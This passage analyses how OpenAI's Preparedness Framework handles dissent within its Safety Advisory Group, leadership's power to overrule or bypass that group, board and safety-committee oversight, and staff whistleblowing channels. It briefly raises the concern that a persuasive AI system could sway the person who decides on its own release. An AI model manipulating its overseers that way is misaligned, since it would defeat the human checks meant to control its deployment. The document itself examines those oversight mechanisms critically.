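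OpenAI's lawyers might worry more about lawsuits. If a released model helped someone cause mass harm, a memo in which three advisers had warned of it would be among the most damaging documents a claimant could find. But OpenAI already creates a document of that kind when it assesses residual risk in the Safeguards Report, so a written dissent would only add to the legal exposure it already has. If OpenAI had good reasons for going ahead, a file showing that it heard the warning, ordered another test and weighed those reasons would also be easier to defend than a file that omits the disagreement. If its reasons were bad, a court probably ought to see the memo.

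Recording names also makes it easier to assign blame. Members might start dissenting to protect themselves, and the chief executive would receive many objections that nobody quite believes. Asking for a specific reason and, where possible, a prediction would make that harder, because a member who writes "I expect better software to push this model past the threshold within three months" can be proved wrong in a way that someone who writes "I have concerns" can't. Members of the majority are also partly protected from blame, because they don't make the final decision.

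Lack of time is a smaller obstacle to recording dissent. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching the conclusion it reported, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. A group working at that pace can't wait for someone to draft a paper, but it could write down two sentences from anyone who disagrees and let them add the rest later in the week. OpenAI could require this by adding one line to the framework rewrite that Constantin reported in August.

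## When leadership rejects or bypasses the advice

The chief executive may disagree with a recommendation even when the SAG has agreed on it. In the earlier example, the group wanted to limit a new model to vetted customers, and the chief executive wanted a general release. Under both versions of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board intervenes.

### Advice, findings and decisions

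In 2025, OpenAI gave the SAG the job of making recommendations and made Leadership responsible for "all final decisions", including whether to deploy a model. Leadership can "approve or reject" the group's recommendations. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 left the final say with the chief executive, although a spokesperson told Obsolete the same day that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG.

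It is less clear whether the chief executive can overrule the SAG's findings as well as its advice. The SAG can "determine" that a model has reached High, and it then recommends safeguards. On one reading, the finding belongs to the SAG, so the chief executive could reject the safeguards but couldn't declare the model less capable than the SAG found it. But the phrase "all final decisions" suggests that the chief executive can overrule findings too. So does a scenario in OpenAI's 2023 framework, in which Leadership "agrees" that a model's risk level is high before approving the SAG's plan.

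A chief executive who could lower a model's rating from High wouldn't have to argue that weak safeguards are good enough.

### How much risk the chief executive can accept

No safeguard works perfectly, so someone has to accept some risk whenever OpenAI releases a High model. In 2025 OpenAI made accepting "any residual risks" part of Leadership's job. The 2023 framework didn't include that phrase and barred the release of any model that scored above medium after safeguards.

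OpenAI replaced that limit with a rule that, before deployment, a High model "must have" safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The SAG assesses whether the safeguards meet that standard. If it finds that they don't and the chief executive releases the model anyway, has OpenAI broken its own framework?

On a strict reading of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive would violate it by releasing a model whose safeguards the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had judged insufficient. Sufficient safeguards are a condition of release, the SAG judges whether OpenAI has met that condition, and the chief executive may accept only the risk that remains afterwards. An employee could then report the release as a violation. On a lenient reading, the chief executive makes all final decisions, including this one, and may simply think the safeguards are better than the SAG does. OpenAI would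 probably apply the text this way, since all the SAG's recommendations go to Leadership for a final decision. A chief executive who agreed that the safeguards were insufficient and released the model anyway would break the framework on either reading, but presumably no chief executive would say so openly.

OpenAI hasn't set a numerical limit on residual risk. Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, which is near the bottom of what OpenAI counts as severe harm. The expected damage is $200 million a year. A popular model might well earn more than that, but the company would keep the revenue while the public bore most of the damage. A chief executive who weighed only the company's interests would therefore accept too much risk. SAG members work for the same company and may share some of this bias, though a delayed launch probably affects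 them less personally than it affects the chief executive.

### The no-filibuster clause

The SAG could stall a release by requesting one study after another, without ever advising against the release. This would resemble a filibuster in the US Senate, where a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote on a bill.

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or decide without it. The 2023 and 2025 versions of the company's Preparedness Framework state, in nearly identical words, that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" and that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The statement is in brackets at the end of the decision process in the 2023 version and, rather oddly, in the list of the SAG's responsibilities in the 2025 version.

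The permission is much broader than its stated purpose requires. To prevent a filibuster, OpenAI would need only a deadline. For example, Leadership could decide without a recommendation if the SAG hadn't made one after ten days. As written, the permission lets Leadership decide before the SAG has seen a report. OpenAI does describe Leadership's decisions as "informed by SAG's recommendations", which implies that Leadership will normally have them.

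The clause is also more harmful now than it would have been in 2023, although its wording has barely changed. A chief executive who skipped the SAG then would still have faced the Preparedness team's scorecard, a rule that tied release to the score, and a board that received the team's monthly report. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG itself judges the capability level and the safeguards. If Leadership skips the group, the test results should still exist, because every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, but Leadership may be the only people who have judged what they mean.

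### Rejecting advice and deciding without it

When a chief executive rejects the SAG's advice, OpenAI has a record of what the group thought, and anyone with access can compare it with what the company did. A decision made without the SAG leaves much less of a record. In two intermediate cases, Leadership neither rejects the advice nor follows it.

| What Leadership does | What the SAG has produced | What an employee could learn on request |
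|---|---|---|
| Rejects a finding that safeguards are insufficient | A decision with reasons, which OpenAI has promised to document | That the SAG wanted stronger safeguards or a narrower release |
| Releases the model while the SAG waits for more tests | A request for tests, but no finding on the safeguards | The results so far, and probably that the SAG wanted more |
| Decides before the SAG considers the model | Nothing | The test results |
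| Approves the advice but doesn't pay for the safeguards | A decision with reasons | What the SAG recommended, but not that the work is unfinished |

Releasing a model while tests are still running may be the most tempting way to bypass the advice, because the chief executive can truthfully say they haven't rejected anything. Leadership could also underfund the work, since OpenAI made it responsible for resourcing the framework, including any additional work on safeguards. For example, a chief executive could approve a new monitoring system but give it two engineers when it needs twenty.

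In the 2025 framework, OpenAI doesn't require Leadership to:

- give written reasons for rejecting the SAG's advice;
- wait before acting against it;
- refer the disagreement to the board.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to document "decisions", which would naturally have included the chief executive's, but its 2025 promise covers only the SAG's side. OpenAI can give public reasons for a release without mentioning that its advisers wanted something else.

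Even a two-day waiting period would give the SAG Chair time to contact the board's committee before an irreversible release. OpenAI can withdraw a model from ChatGPT if the SAG turns out to be right, but it can't take back a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download.

The SAG still has options after a rejection. OpenAI said it would review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they weren't working, so the group could return with evidence from real use. The group also oversees adherence to the framework and could tell Leadership that it thinks a release breaks the rules. If the chief executive has designated someone else to make the decision, the group could ask the chief executive to reconsider, although OpenAI hasn't set out any such appeal. The framework doesn't prohibit SAG members from writing to the board's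 Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or instruct them to do so.

### Decisions during training and internal use

Leadership or a research team may also make important decisions long before a release. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The post covers research, internal deployment and external deployment.

This wording shows that OpenAI still considers the SAG a place to take such determinations, including some made before release, but it doesn't show that the SAG reviews all of them. Reviewers usually assess a determination that someone else has already made, so the SAG may get involved only after a team has reached a view. The wording also doesn't specify who decides whether to involve the SAG or what happens if the SAG disagrees.

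How much the word "may" changes depends on the stage:

- **External deployment.** The 2025 framework already requires the SAG to review every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. If "may" made that review optional, it would contradict the framework.
- **Internal deployment.** The framework already covers agents that substantially advance the frontier, and large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. It doesn't clearly cover more ordinary internal models, so for those an optional review could be an addition.
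- **Research.** The SAG can request deep dives on models that may be near Critical, and OpenAI selects a version of a model for coverage during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. Otherwise the group has little guaranteed role in training, and "may" could give it more than it had.

Optional review also means the SAG can be bypassed without anyone deciding to bypass it. A team leader who feels sure that a model is ready for internal use can simply not ask the group. The SAG has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but only if someone brings the model to its attention. These early decisions can affect outsiders too. The attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, took place during a test.

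It would help the SAG if OpenAI adopted its own September proposal for structured safety documentation during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the early documents may fall well short, but even a rough written argument would give advisers something specific to object to before training continued.

### What the critics say

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic criticism. It applies affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible, easy or hard for its users, to the clauses on Leadership, the SSC and the SAG. It grades whether each clause allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. In this scheme, people can get around any clause that does not demand or refuse an action.

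They concluded that the framework requests some safety measures but demands none, and that it allows the chief executive to reject the SAG's recommendations and bypass risk evaluations. The text clearly supports the claim about recommendations, but the claim about evaluations is weaker. They base it on the no-filibuster clause, which allows Leadership to decide without the SAG. OpenAI separately says that every covered model undergoes automated tests before deployment, so a chief executive could bypass the SAG and still have to let those tests run.

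The paper's tables also omit the rule that High models must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, which is the closest thing in the framework to a demand. The reason may be that a rule OpenAI enforces on itself isn't a guarantee, since the paper describes the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But by that test, no voluntary policy could demand anything. The paper also grades the no-filibuster clause as a refusal, the strongest kind of bar, although OpenAI enforces that clause on itself too. The chief executive could give up the power it grants at any time by promising to follow the SAG's advice.

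Coggins and colleagues also say that the chief executive co-leads the SSC, citing OpenAI's announcement of the committee's formation, which listed Sam Altman among its leaders. That seems out of date, because OpenAI later made the SSC an independent board committee that could delay releases, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

They make an underappreciated argument that relying on one person's judgment is especially risky if AI systems become very persuasive, because a system might influence the person who decides whether to release it. A group of advisers could be misled in the same way, but the system would have to persuade more people. If the chief executive can overrule the whole group, the system only has to persuade the chief executive.

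*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, sums up the arrangement as "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." The "full stop" is an exaggeration, since Mowshowitz immediately adds that the board can technically reverse the call. The summary is otherwise fair, and it fits the 2023 version too. His review of that version, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, describes a process in which the SAG recommends, Leadership decides and the board can overrule.

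Mowshowitz also wrote that Leadership can revise the framework however it wants, and that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Leadership does decide on revisions, but the SAG reviews them first and the board can reverse them. OpenAI did make commitments, such as documenting the SAG's reasoning, though some are weak. Mowshowitz's broader worry is that OpenAI wouldn't keep to the requirements if they conflicted with what Leadership wanted. The release of Astra, a Critical model, gives that worry some support, because OpenAI hadn't first published the update it had said it expected to make. That doesn't show that Leadership overrode the SAG, whose recommendation on Astra isn't public in any detail.

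### Should the SAG have a veto?

Mowshowitz would like the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board each to be able to stop a release or a training run. One objection is that an advisory group with a veto could block urgent safety measures as well as releases. If OpenAI discovers overnight that a model is helping people attack hospitals, the chief executive should be able to withdraw it without waiting for the advisers.

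That is a good reason to let the chief executive act alone in an emergency, but not to let them release a model alone. OpenAI could let Leadership pause or restrict a model at any time but require the SAG's agreement before a release. The framework's fast track for urgent reports would also reduce the need to bypass the SAG.

Some decisions would be hard to classify under such a rule. If OpenAI wanted to give a powerful hacking model to hospitals and power companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers did, the decision would be both a release and a safety measure. Delay might leave the hospitals exposed, but going ahead might give the model to an attacker who had broken into one of them. The SAG and the chief executive could disagree about which rule applied before they discussed the risk.

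Adding vetoes also blocks more safe releases, an effect that is easy to underestimate. If each of the four bodies mistakenly blocked one safe release in ten and missed half of the dangerous ones, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 34 per cent of safe releases and let through about 6 per cent of dangerous ones. A single decision-maker with the same error rates would block 10 per cent of safe releases and let through 50 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding vetoes therefore looks worthwhile when a dangerous release could kill thousands of people, though the bodies' errors would overlap, as with votes inside the SAG, so they would catch fewer dangerous releases than calculated here.

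An advisory role can also make people more candid. Members may be more willing to object on a hunch if the chief executive will weigh their objection than if it would automatically cancel a launch. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible, because the chief executive can't shift part of the blame to the SAG by saying it approved the release. But the board needs to know what advice the chief executive rejected and why, which may be unclear without written reasons.

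A veto over launches would also give the chief executive a stronger motive to appoint SAG members who wouldn't use it. At present, the chief executive can reject the group's advice, and so has less reason to fill it with agreeable people. OpenAI would probably need to give someone else a say in appointments before a veto offered much protection.

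## What the board sees and when it can reverse a decision

The board can overrule the chief executive, so a SAG member who lost the argument inside the group could still prevail if the directors agreed with them. So could the whole SAG if the chief executive had rejected its advice. But directors can only act on the information they receive, and OpenAI promised to send them much more in 2023 than it promised in 2025.

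### What OpenAI promised to send the board

In 2023 OpenAI described three ways the board would receive information without asking for it. The Preparedness team would send the SAG, Leadership and the board a monthly report with its latest risk ratings, forecasts and any protective steps it suggested. The SAG Chair would share each case with the board when forwarding it to Leadership. More generally, the board would receive "appropriate documentation (i.e., without needing to proactively ask)".

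In 2025 OpenAI promised that the SSC would be "given visibility into processes" and could review decisions and require reports from Leadership. The full board already had all of this in 2023, so the 2025 changes to the flow of information were mostly cuts.

| What OpenAI promises | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report from the staff who run the tests | Monthly, to the whole board | No promise |
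| The SAG's case to Leadership | The Chair shares it with the board | No promise |
| Documents without asking | Yes, if "appropriate" | No promise |
| Visibility into processes | Whole board | SSC |
| Right to review decisions and require reports | Whole board | SSC |
| Power to reverse a decision | Whole board | Whole board |

OpenAI's list of changes for 2025 includes an item on clarifying governance. It describes the SAG's role and mentions none of these deletions.

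The monthly report mattered for dissent because Leadership didn't write it. Suppose the Preparedness team thought a model was close to giving novices real help with a pathogen, and the chief executive thought the team was being alarmist. The directors and the chief executive would have received the same report of the team's view. He could have argued against it, but he couldn't have kept it from them without breaking a published promise. Under the 2025 text, the SSC has to know there is something to ask about and then request the information from Leadership, whose decision may be the one in dispute.

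Another advantage of a fixed schedule is that people notice when a report doesn't arrive. If reports come only on request, a director can't tell whether a quiet month means that nothing is wrong or that nobody has mentioned a problem.

The 2023 arrangement had weaknesses too. Leadership, the SAG Chair or the board could change how often the report came. The team's members worked for the chief executive, and someone had to decide which documents were "appropriate". The 2023 text also does not show that OpenAI actually sent a report every month. Monthly test results may be a poor way to inform directors who have other jobs. A specialist committee that asks pointed questions could learn more from fewer documents, but OpenAI could have created the committee and kept the report.

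The practice may have continued after OpenAI dropped the promise, and the company has made similar promises elsewhere. In September 2024, OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. The SSC and the board would also keep receiving regular reports on technical assessments and post-release monitoring, and the SSC would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.

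These promises may well still hold, but OpenAI didn't repeat them in the 2025 framework, so an employee who thought the board wasn't being informed would have trouble saying this violated the framework. The contact with safety staff is probably the most useful to a dissenter, because a director could hear a doubt from the person who has it. But OpenAI didn't explain who chooses the representatives, and a manager might not send the engineer who thinks the launch is a mistake.

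### How the SSC gained its powers

The board created the SSC on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman led the committee, which would make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Altman was also chief executive, so he helped lead a committee that advised the board on his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including Aleksander Mądry, then head of Preparedness.

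In September 2024 Altman left the committee, as Fortune (2024) reported, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI listed D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, as the other members.

The list included no employees, which made the committee more independent but removed the person who ran the dangerous-capability tests from its meetings. The tradeoff was probably worthwhile, since few heads of Preparedness would contradict a chief executive in the same meeting. But it left the committee more dependent on what Leadership chose to include in its briefings.

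The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. At first OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could delay one alone. By February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the rest of the board.

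### What the state agreements added

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

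The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI under which the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same power in almost the same words.

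That clause could help the three SAG members who lost the argument in the earlier example. The SSC could side with them and hold the model back even though the SAG had found it below High, without having to show that the SAG had misjudged the threshold.

The California memorandum also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to reverse decisions. If a release can't go ahead without the committee's approval, a busy or divided committee that fails to act would delay the release instead of letting it through.

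The wording doesn't establish that the SSC approves every model. "Effective" might mean only that the SSC can block whatever it objects to, and some releases might not count as actions on safety. The contract may clarify this, but the memorandum requires OpenAI to give it to the attorney general, not to publish it.

The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". That is decent evidence that the SSC was already doing more than the framework describes, and perhaps approving some releases in advance. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) lists the approval rights among the reasons the outcome was a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The group still thought the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

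These powers are also harder to remove than a clause in the framework, because OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the SSC's authority. Disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court. An employee probably couldn't bring one, because the terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general. The employee could still tell the attorney general's office what they knew.

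The newest known member of the SSC is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation described him as a non-voting observer on the PBC board.

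Both states gave OpenAI a year after the restructuring to have a second director, besides Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before that deadline, satisfies Delaware's wording. California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 and so exclude Christiano.

### When the board can reverse a decision

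The board may use its power "where necessary", a phrase OpenAI doesn't define in either version of the framework. OpenAI also doesn't set:

- a trigger, such as a rejected recommendation, that obliges the directors to look at a decision;
- a deadline for them to act;
- a duty to consider a minority view, or to explain why they left a decision alone.

The framework gives the directors a lot of freedom. They would comply with it whether they reversed a release because of an anonymous letter or declined to discuss a release that the whole SAG opposed.

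Under the 2025 framework, the SSC reviews decisions and "the Board" can reverse them. As written, this means an objection has to pass from Leadership to the SSC and then to the other directors, and either Leadership or the SSC could fail to pass it on. For releases, the state agreements remove the need to reach the other directors, because the SSC can halt a release itself. If all four members named in September 2024 are still on the committee, Christiano is the fifth, and a dissenter would presumably need to persuade three of the five.

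The path may be longer for a decision about training. The SSC oversees safety in both development and deployment, but the strongest measure named in either state document is halting a release. Suppose a SAG member thinks OpenAI should stop training a model that may have reached Critical. The SSC could require safeguards and might be able to withhold its approval, but the clearest authority to stop the training is the board's power to reverse any decision. The chief executive may sit on that board, as Altman did when it created the SSC, and the framework doesn't require him to leave the room while the directors discuss his decision.

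It's also slightly unclear which board OpenAI means. It wrote the framework before the restructuring, when "the OpenAI Board of Directors" was the nonprofit's board. The natural reading is that the power stayed with the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, but the PBC has its own board and OpenAI hasn't updated the text.

### Whether the power protects a dissenter

For the reversal power to protect someone who is right about a dangerous model, four things have to be true:

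1. The board learns that someone disagrees, and why.
2. It learns early enough to prevent the harm.
3. It can judge who is right.
4. It is willing to overrule the chief executive.

If any of these fails, the decision stands, however good the objection. If each had, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it do, the board would act on only about 24 per cent of sound objections. Raising the chance that the board learns of a disagreement to 95 per cent would increase that to about 33 per cent, so even with better reporting the board wouldn't act on most sound objections.

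#### Does the board learn of the disagreement?

The board is most likely to reverse a decision when the whole Safety Advisory Group (SAG) disagrees with Leadership. In 2023 the directors would have received the SAG Chair's case and could have compared it with what the chief executive did. Since 2025 they have had to ask for the case or rely on a briefing from the people who rejected the advice.

Dissent from a minority within the SAG is less likely to reach the board, since nobody has to tell the board about a split and the documents it can request may not mention one. An employee outside the group would have to contact a director personally or use a channel such as the integrity hotline.

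The state agreements let Kolter, as chair of the SSC, attend all meetings of the PBC board and its committees. They also give him everything the board regularly receives, plus any other safety material it gets. This access can help him learn of a disagreement only if someone has told the PBC board about it.

A more promising provision gives the nonprofit access to the PBC's employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable. The SSC could presumably use this provision to speak to SAG members without Leadership present.

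The SSC could also solve much of the problem, without a new rule, by asking the SAG Chair before every major release whether anyone in the group disagreed. Even a Chair who would not volunteer that three members had objected would probably not deny it when asked.

#### Does it learn in time?

A monthly report was never a reliable way to stop a particular launch. If the chief executive approved a model the day after one report and released it two weeks later, the next report would arrive about two weeks after the release. The Chair's case was more useful because the board received it before the decision, at the same time as Leadership. When time is short, its deletion hurts a dissenter more than the other deletions do.

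The SSC's briefings on major releases could fill the gap if they take place before launch, but OpenAI didn't specify when they happen. It reported that the SSC had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a 2024 model, but didn't make clear whether the committee finished before the release. An approval right would fill the gap for any release it covered, since OpenAI would have to wait for approval before launching.

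Neither version of the framework gives the board a role in the fast track for sudden risks. This is sensible when the urgent step is to restrict a model, because directors can lift the restriction later. It is more worrying when people disagree about whether the restriction goes far enough.

#### Can it judge who is right?

Kolter was the only AI researcher among the four directors OpenAI named in September 2024. D'Angelo co-founded Quora, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. Nakasone once ran the US National Security Agency, so he should be able to follow an argument about hacking. Christiano is a second AI researcher and has advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of the five is a biologist, so if a virologist on the SAG thought her colleagues had underestimated how much a model could help with pathogens, the committee would need outside advice to tell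 whether she was right.

The board should be able to get expert advice. When the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), OpenAI said it would consult outside safety and security experts, including former cybersecurity officials. But those experts would have little to assess if they received only a recommendation without the minority's reasons.

Directors need less expertise when the members agree about the facts and disagree only about how much risk to accept, since a former general counsel can judge that as well as an engineer. Directors may even be better placed to judge it than the chief executive. Under the state agreements, the PBC's directors may consider only the company's mission on safety and security matters, not the financial interests of stockholders. California's version also applies this rule to decisions by members of the SSC. The agreements don't clearly apply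 it to the chief executive when he acts as an executive, so the board could reject a risk that he had accepted partly for the revenue.

#### Is it willing to act?

A chief executive who is overruled may resign or take the dispute public, so directors who remove one weak safeguard may have to find a new head of the company. Current directors will be well aware of this from the board's 2023 dispute with Altman.

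The people who would have to act also help run the business. When it restructured, OpenAI said that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter would also sit on the PBC's board. Two directors who joined in 2026, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, also sit on both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, argued that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors. Directors who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves. His argument applies less to the power to halt a release, which he called a "silver lining", because the SSC's chair is not on the PBC board and the committee can use that power without removing anyone. But a director who has approved an ambitious sales plan may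 still be reluctant to delay the product, even if the law requires her to disregard the plan.

Christiano's appointment makes the board somewhat more likely to act. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, though he warned that these figures were rough and subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. Someone with those beliefs would presumably listen to a SAG member who thought a model was unsafe.

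He is still only one member of the committee. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and the leadership took these risks. But people usually say kind things about new colleagues, so his comment is weak evidence of how the other members would vote.

The board's power to reverse a decision could protect dissenters even if the board never uses it, because a chief executive who expects the board to overrule him may strengthen the safeguards first. A healthy board probably has most of its influence this way. But this works only if the chief executive expects the directors to find out about the objection, so the missing reports weaken the threat of reversal as well as the power itself.

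### The power can also favour release

The board could also reverse a cautious decision. If the chief executive withheld a model on the SAG's advice, the directors could order its release, and the framework wouldn't require them to consult the SAG first.

A member of the SAG could have respectable reasons to believe that the group had demanded excessive safeguards on a model that would help hospitals find flaws in their systems, and the board could agree. The rule that directors consider only the mission wouldn't necessarily stop them from agreeing. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that delay deprives people of those benefits or lets a less careful company take the lead.

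Under the state agreements, by contrast, the SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, but neither agreement gives it the power to order a release or to remove safeguards that Leadership wants. If the full board tried to release a model over the chief executive's objection, the SSC could presumably still halt it. However, the SSC's members sit on the same board, and the nonprofit's directors could try to change the committee's authority after notifying the attorney general.

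### Whether the board has used it

Neither OpenAI's 2024 announcements about the SSC nor the two state documents describe a case in which the committee or the board reversed a decision. The California Attorney General's memorandum records that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, but doesn't indicate that it had ever done so.

Outsiders have little reason for confidence in the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's for-profit business, and critics have taken the lack of visible action as a bad sign. In a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim goes too far, because a committee could object in a private briefing and persuade the chief executive to add a safeguard without leaving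 any public evidence.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether the board influenced a decision. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI presented this as the company's own decision, and the article doesn't mention the board or the SSC. The simplest explanation is that Leadership decided and the directors had no reason to object. But the SSC may have refused its approval, or Leadership may have expected it to, and the public account would look much the same.

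Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make the SSC's work easier to judge by publishing how many times a year the committee has delayed a release or required further safeguards, without naming the models or the people who objected. The PBC already has to report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, and it could include the figure in that report.

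## The integrity hotline and other ways for staff to raise concerns

An employee outside the SAG who thinks the group or the chief executive has misjudged a model would normally start by telling a manager or objecting in a launch meeting. If that fails, the employee can use the company's formal channels, which include an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI lets any employee use its Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns "about its implementation". The second category is broad enough to include a concern that testers had too little time, even if nobody broke a rule. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" reports of possible noncompliance, and to take corrective action where it substantiates a report, but it doesn't say what it will do about a concern that involves no breach.

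### How OpenAI came to publish the policy

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024. The next month, Vox reported that the company's exit papers contained secrecy and non-disparagement terms that stopped former employees from criticising it. Someone who had resigned over an unsafe release could hardly have explained why. In a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI apologised, dropped the non-disparagement terms and released former staff from them unless the promise was mutual. It also said it had never taken vested equity from people who didn't sign.

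In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter, "Right to Warn". Its demands, as TechRepublic reported, included an end to enforcing non-disparagement agreements and an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk. The signatories wanted this channel to be open to former employees too, and to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These met the demand only in part, because hotline reports go to company staff, who decide whether to tell the board.

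The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators, and required staff to waive their right to whistleblower compensation (relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). US senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman in August that he was worried the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley 2024).

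OpenAI then published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated October 2024. In it, the company said it did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies. This looks like an answer to the complaint, though it didn't mention compensation. The 2025 framework links to this version.

The current version is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January 2026. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, had assessed the 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. That is real praise, but there were few public policies to compare it with. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey published two months earlier, xAI and Anthropic both reported having policies they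 didn't publish.

### What staff can report

The policy covers everyone who works for OpenAI, including interns, contractors and anyone else providing services. It generally excludes former employees, except where EU whistleblower law requires it to cover them. An evaluator in San Francisco who resigns over a release would therefore do better to file her report before leaving.

OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking the law or company policy, and includes fraud, harassment and "intentional violations of AI policies". An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's capabilities.

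AI Safety Concerns also include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. A manager who knowingly skips a required test could be committing misconduct, while a team that forgets the same test has created an AI Safety Concern. The label matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns, and it says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

This seems to conflict with the 2025 framework, in which OpenAI promised to investigate any reported noncompliance, intentional or not. The word "appropriately" may be loose enough for a review to count as an investigation. Or OpenAI may investigate more fully whenever someone alleges a breach of the framework, whatever the general policy provides. An employee who reports an accidental breach can at least quote the framework and ask for an investigation.

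| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of safety policy treated as misconduct | All | Intentional ones |
| Disagreement over a launch | Goes to the team in charge of the subject | Compliance reviews it with subject experts |
| Board committee that may hear | Audit Committee, for some kinds of misconduct | Audit Committee for serious misconduct; SSC for safety concerns |
| First reply | No deadline | Two business days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns |
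| Feedback | Possible, for people who give their names | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice that the review is over for safety concerns |
| Trying to identify an anonymous reporter | Prohibited | No stated prohibition |

The 2026 policy is mostly an improvement for safety disagreements. Under the 2024 version, a complaint about a launch went to "the appropriate teams" responsible for the subject, who could easily have been the people who approved the launch.

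### How the hotline works

Staff can contact the Integrity Line at any hour, orally or in writing, without giving their name. OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line and can reply to anonymous reporters through the system without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them.

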